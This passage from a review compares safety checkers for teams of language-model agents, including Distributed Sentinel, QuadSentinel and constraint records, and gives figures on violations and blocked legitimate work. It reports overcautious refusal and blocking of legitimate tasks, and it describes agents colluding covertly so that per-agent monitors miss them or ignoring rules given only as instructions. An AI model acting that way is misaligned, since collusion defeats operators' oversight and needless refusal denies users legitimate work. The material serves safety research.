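| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.2% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.6% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.1% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 88.1% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 97.5% | 5.0% |

All the models had the same information, so the differences in the first column must reflect how cautious they were. Caution is a crude substitute for knowing the policy, because an agent that refuses every doubtful request will also refuse legitimate ones. Wu and Gong suggest that the more cautious models were safer but completed less work, but they do not report how many of the 40 legitimate workflows each model completed.

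The exact rates are also uncertain. The study gives an overall violation rate of 13.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, but its breakdown by type of violation implies about 4%. The large differences between models are probably still real.

### A checker that asks other agents

Wu and Gong call their checker Distributed Sentinel. It places a small program, a sidecar, beside each agent to intercept its messages and tool calls. For information that crosses from one area to another, it works as follows:

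1. When an agent sends information, its sidecar attaches a signed token that identifies the source.
2. The token stays with the information even if another agent summarises or translates it.
3. Before an agent takes a sensitive action, such as emailing a customer, its sidecar asks the source's sidecar whether that use is allowed.
4. The source's sidecar answers yes or no, and a single "no" blocks the action.

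Each sidecar checks one agent, using that agent's own record and a one-bit answer for each source, so it does not need to see the whole joint action. The answers act as a shared signal, and an inspector with a record of them could still check each agent separately. The process adds about a tenth of a second to each action.

Wu and Gong compared it with two simpler checks: GPT-5.4 judging one action at a time, and a filter that looked for keywords. They report precision, recall and accuracy, from which one can work out the approximate number of mistakes:

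| Checker | Violations missed, of 160 | Legitimate cases blocked, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 83 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 judging one action | 42 | 0 |
| Distributed Sentinel | 6 | 11 |

The wider view caught far more violations, but it also blocked more than a quarter of the legitimate cases, while the narrower checks blocked none. Extra information can reduce false alarms by showing that an apparently risky action is safe, but Distributed Sentinel mainly uses it to find more reasons to block. Its tokens stay attached even when a summary no longer contains anything confidential, and Wu and Gong accept the resulting false alarms to avoid missing violations.

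The false-alarm rate could be much lower in everyday work, because the benchmark's legitimate cases are designed to resemble violations. In a separate study, 24 security, software and compliance staff reviewed a sample of the checker's decisions and estimated that it would block less than 2% of legitimate operations. This estimate reflects their opinion of the likely disruption and does not measure completed work.

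A yes-or-no answer may also reduce capability because it leaves out the reason for a refusal. In the Titan example, the marketing agent learns only that it can't send the email, which protects the engineering department's information. If the agent also learned which word was the problem, it could remove the name and still tell customers about the improvement.

The study also tested something close to a joint check, a program with full access to each item's sensitivity, its owner and the permitted transfers. The program agreed with the benchmark's labels in 197 of 200 cases, compared with 183 for Distributed Sentinel. Wu and Gong designed both the program's rules and the benchmark, so the close agreement is not surprising. The program also worked from structured descriptions, while Distributed Sentinel had to infer what each message referred to. The comparison measures how often each checker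 classified actions correctly under these different conditions, but it does not measure how much work a team could complete under either checker.

### Guards that read the whole conversation

QuadSentinel, which Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *QuadSentinel*, introduced, comes closer to a joint check while the team is working. A language model first translates a written policy into logical rules, such as "do not publish sensitive information". During the task, four components examine every message and action:

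- One tracks relevant facts, such as whether a message contains a password.
- Another keeps a risk score for each agent.
- A third checks the facts against the rules.
- The last decides whether to block the message or action, and gives a reason that the agent can use to correct it.

On a benchmark of web-based office tasks, QuadSentinel made the right decision in 93.6% of cases and blocked 3.4% of safe ones. ShieldAgent, a guard designed for single agents, was right in 91.1% of cases and blocked 4.4% of safe ones. When the safety policy was put in the agent's prompt instead, the figures were 77.9% and 24.2%. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests and harmless variants, QuadSentinel was right in 91.5% of cases and blocked 2.3% of safe ones.

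These results do not isolate the benefit of watching a whole team. On the office tasks, the guards supervised the same single agent. On AgentHarm, QuadSentinel supervised a team, while ShieldAgent supervised a language model on its own. QuadSentinel's advantage could come from its logical rules, its risk scores or the way it reviews its decisions.

QuadSentinel normally updates only the facts most relevant to the latest message, about a tenth of the total, plus any that the rules require. When Yang and colleagues made it consider every fact, it caught the same share of harmful cases but blocked 7.4% of safe ones instead of 2.3%. When they removed the second review of proposed blocks, it caught every harmful case but blocked 34.1% of safe ones. A version that used Qwen3-235B instead of OpenAI's models and lacked the second review blocked 15.9% of AgentHarm's safe cases.

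A joint check in the mathematical examples uses the exact set of safe joint actions. A guard built from language models has to estimate which actions are safe, so its errors can reduce capability even when it has full information. QuadSentinel also increases running time by about a third and nearly doubles the amount of text processed.

### Constraints as shared state

Language-model teams can also lose track of a rule that every agent was given at the start. An orchestrator may leave it out of a summary, or a specialist may interpret permission to inspect a file as permission to change it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this constraint drift in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*. They propose storing important constraints outside the conversation, in a signed record that the system checks before every critical action.

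Each agent would receive a permission limited to one task, set of files and period of time. For example, an agent fixing a login problem could edit only the folder that contains the login code. Its request to make a change would have to cite the current version of the team's constraints, so an agent working from an old summary could not proceed. Permissions could change with the task and still be checked individually. As with the other shared signals, an agent that missed an update would lose useful work but remain safe, provided that the system checked every critical action.

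Li and colleagues tested a simplified version on records of 4,979 completed tasks in healthcare, finance, law and business. With no protection, private information leaked into the final answer in 27.2% of tasks, and into the team's internal messages or shared memory in 68.8%. Filtering only the final answers cut leaks in those answers to 2.9% of tasks but left internal leaks unchanged. Checking each transfer of information cut internal leaks to 4.6%.

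A second test shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Li and colleagues compared several policies for removing private information from these transfers:

| Policy | Tasks with forbidden exposure | Allowed information kept in final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Check final answers only | 32.8% | 78.7% |
| Strict check on every transfer | 0% | 0% |
| Balanced check on every transfer | 1.7% | 100% |

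The strict policy achieved perfect privacy by removing everything the user was supposed to receive, while the balanced policy kept all of it but allowed some exposure. Both policies checked the same transfers, so checking each transfer separately cannot explain the difference.

This was a replay of old records, so it could not show whether a live agent would have asked for missing information, found another solution or failed at a later step. A live team might therefore complete fewer tasks, even though the final answers in the replay kept all the permitted information.

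Even with a shared record, a checker that judges each run of a task separately has limits. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for some policies, such a checker must either miss violations or block some compliant behaviour.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies measured the optimality gap for a team of language-model agents. They use different baselines, and most of them do not measure completed work under a wider check:

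| Study | Restriction or check | Compared with | Completed work measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | CaMeL for each agent, then multi-CaMeL | No CaMeL | Yes |
| Park and colleagues | A privacy rule for each agent | No privacy rules | Yes |
| Sah and colleagues | A verifier for a single agent | No verifier | Yes |
| Wu and Gong | A checker that asks other areas | Agents alone and simpler checkers | No |
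| Yang and colleagues | A guard over all messages and actions | Guards for single agents | No |
| Li and colleagues | Checks on each transfer | Checks on final answers | Only in replay |

An experiment could measure the capability loss directly by running the same team on the same tasks under a joint check and under per-agent rules. Both would enforce the same policy and use the same information. For example, each per-agent checker could read the full record but decide about only one agent.

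The choice of tasks would also matter, because many current benchmarks consist of tasks that an orchestrator can complete one step at a time, where individual permissions forbid few useful combinations of actions. To detect a loss from independent choice, some tasks would need agents to act in parallel under permissions that depend on each other. For example, either of two agents might be allowed to edit a shared file, but not both at once.

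### Needless restriction or protection

Individual checks are hardest to defend when the operator has to set them without knowing the task. An agent barred from publishing cannot publish even a harmless page, and one barred from reading confidential records cannot answer a legitimate question about them. Such rules can also give false security, because a team can break a policy while every agent follows the part it knows. Wu and Gong's results suggest that better-informed checks would prevent many of these violations, although the ones they tested also blocked more legitimate work.

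The case for restricting each agent is that any agent may make a mistake or work against the operator. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, describe how errors can spread when one model's output becomes another's input. A biased summary or wrong inference can become a belief that the whole team shares. Individual restrictions limit the damage at every step. For example, an email agent without access to the payment system cannot send money, even if it is falsely told that someone has approved a payment.

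Bisconti and colleagues argue that restrictions on individual models are necessary but not sufficient, because a densely connected team can fail as a whole even if each member behaves acceptably. Their paper is a conceptual classification with no experiments, so it does not show how often such failures happen or how much individual checks reduce them.

Tool permissions can protect against collusion, where agents secretly coordinate to do something the operator would not allow. Requiring every combination of permitted actions to be safe makes product sets restrictive, but it also prevents agents from producing an unsafe joint action, however closely they coordinate, as long as software outside the agents enforces the permissions.

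This protection covers only dangers that the permissions take into account. For example, if two agents are each allowed to send information that is harmless alone but sensitive when combined, the product set is not safe. The protection also disappears if the rules are only instructions to the agents, since colluding agents can ignore them.

Monitors that read only one agent's record offer much weaker protection against collusion, because each record may look ordinary even when the records together reveal a pattern. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a finding by Rose and colleagues that detecting covert collusion can require combining signals from several agents. Concern about collusion is therefore a reason to monitor the team as a whole as well as to use individual permissions.

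A joint guard can also fail, and a team that relies on it alone may then have no protection. Bisconti and colleagues point out that supervising models may share the weaknesses of the models they supervise, and that several supervisors may make the same mistake or collude. Suppose a guard misses 10% of violations. If a second guard also misses 10%, but its mistakes are independent of the first's, both miss only 1%. If the two guards miss the same cases, the share stays at 10%. Bisconti and colleagues recommend different kinds of oversight with separate authority, and a fixed tool permission is very different from another language model's judgement.

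Operators can combine individual permissions with a joint guard, but the effect on capability depends on which can override the other. A guard that can only block actions the permissions already allow cannot recover any of the joint actions they exclude. To recover them, it would need to be able to grant temporary permissions when it can determine that the combination of actions is safe. If the guard failed, the agents could return to their narrower permissions, much as homes in South Australia fall back to a fixed export limit when they lose their connection. Letting the guard grant permissions would make its mistakes more serious, because a wrongly granted permission could cause harm that the fixed ones would have prevented.
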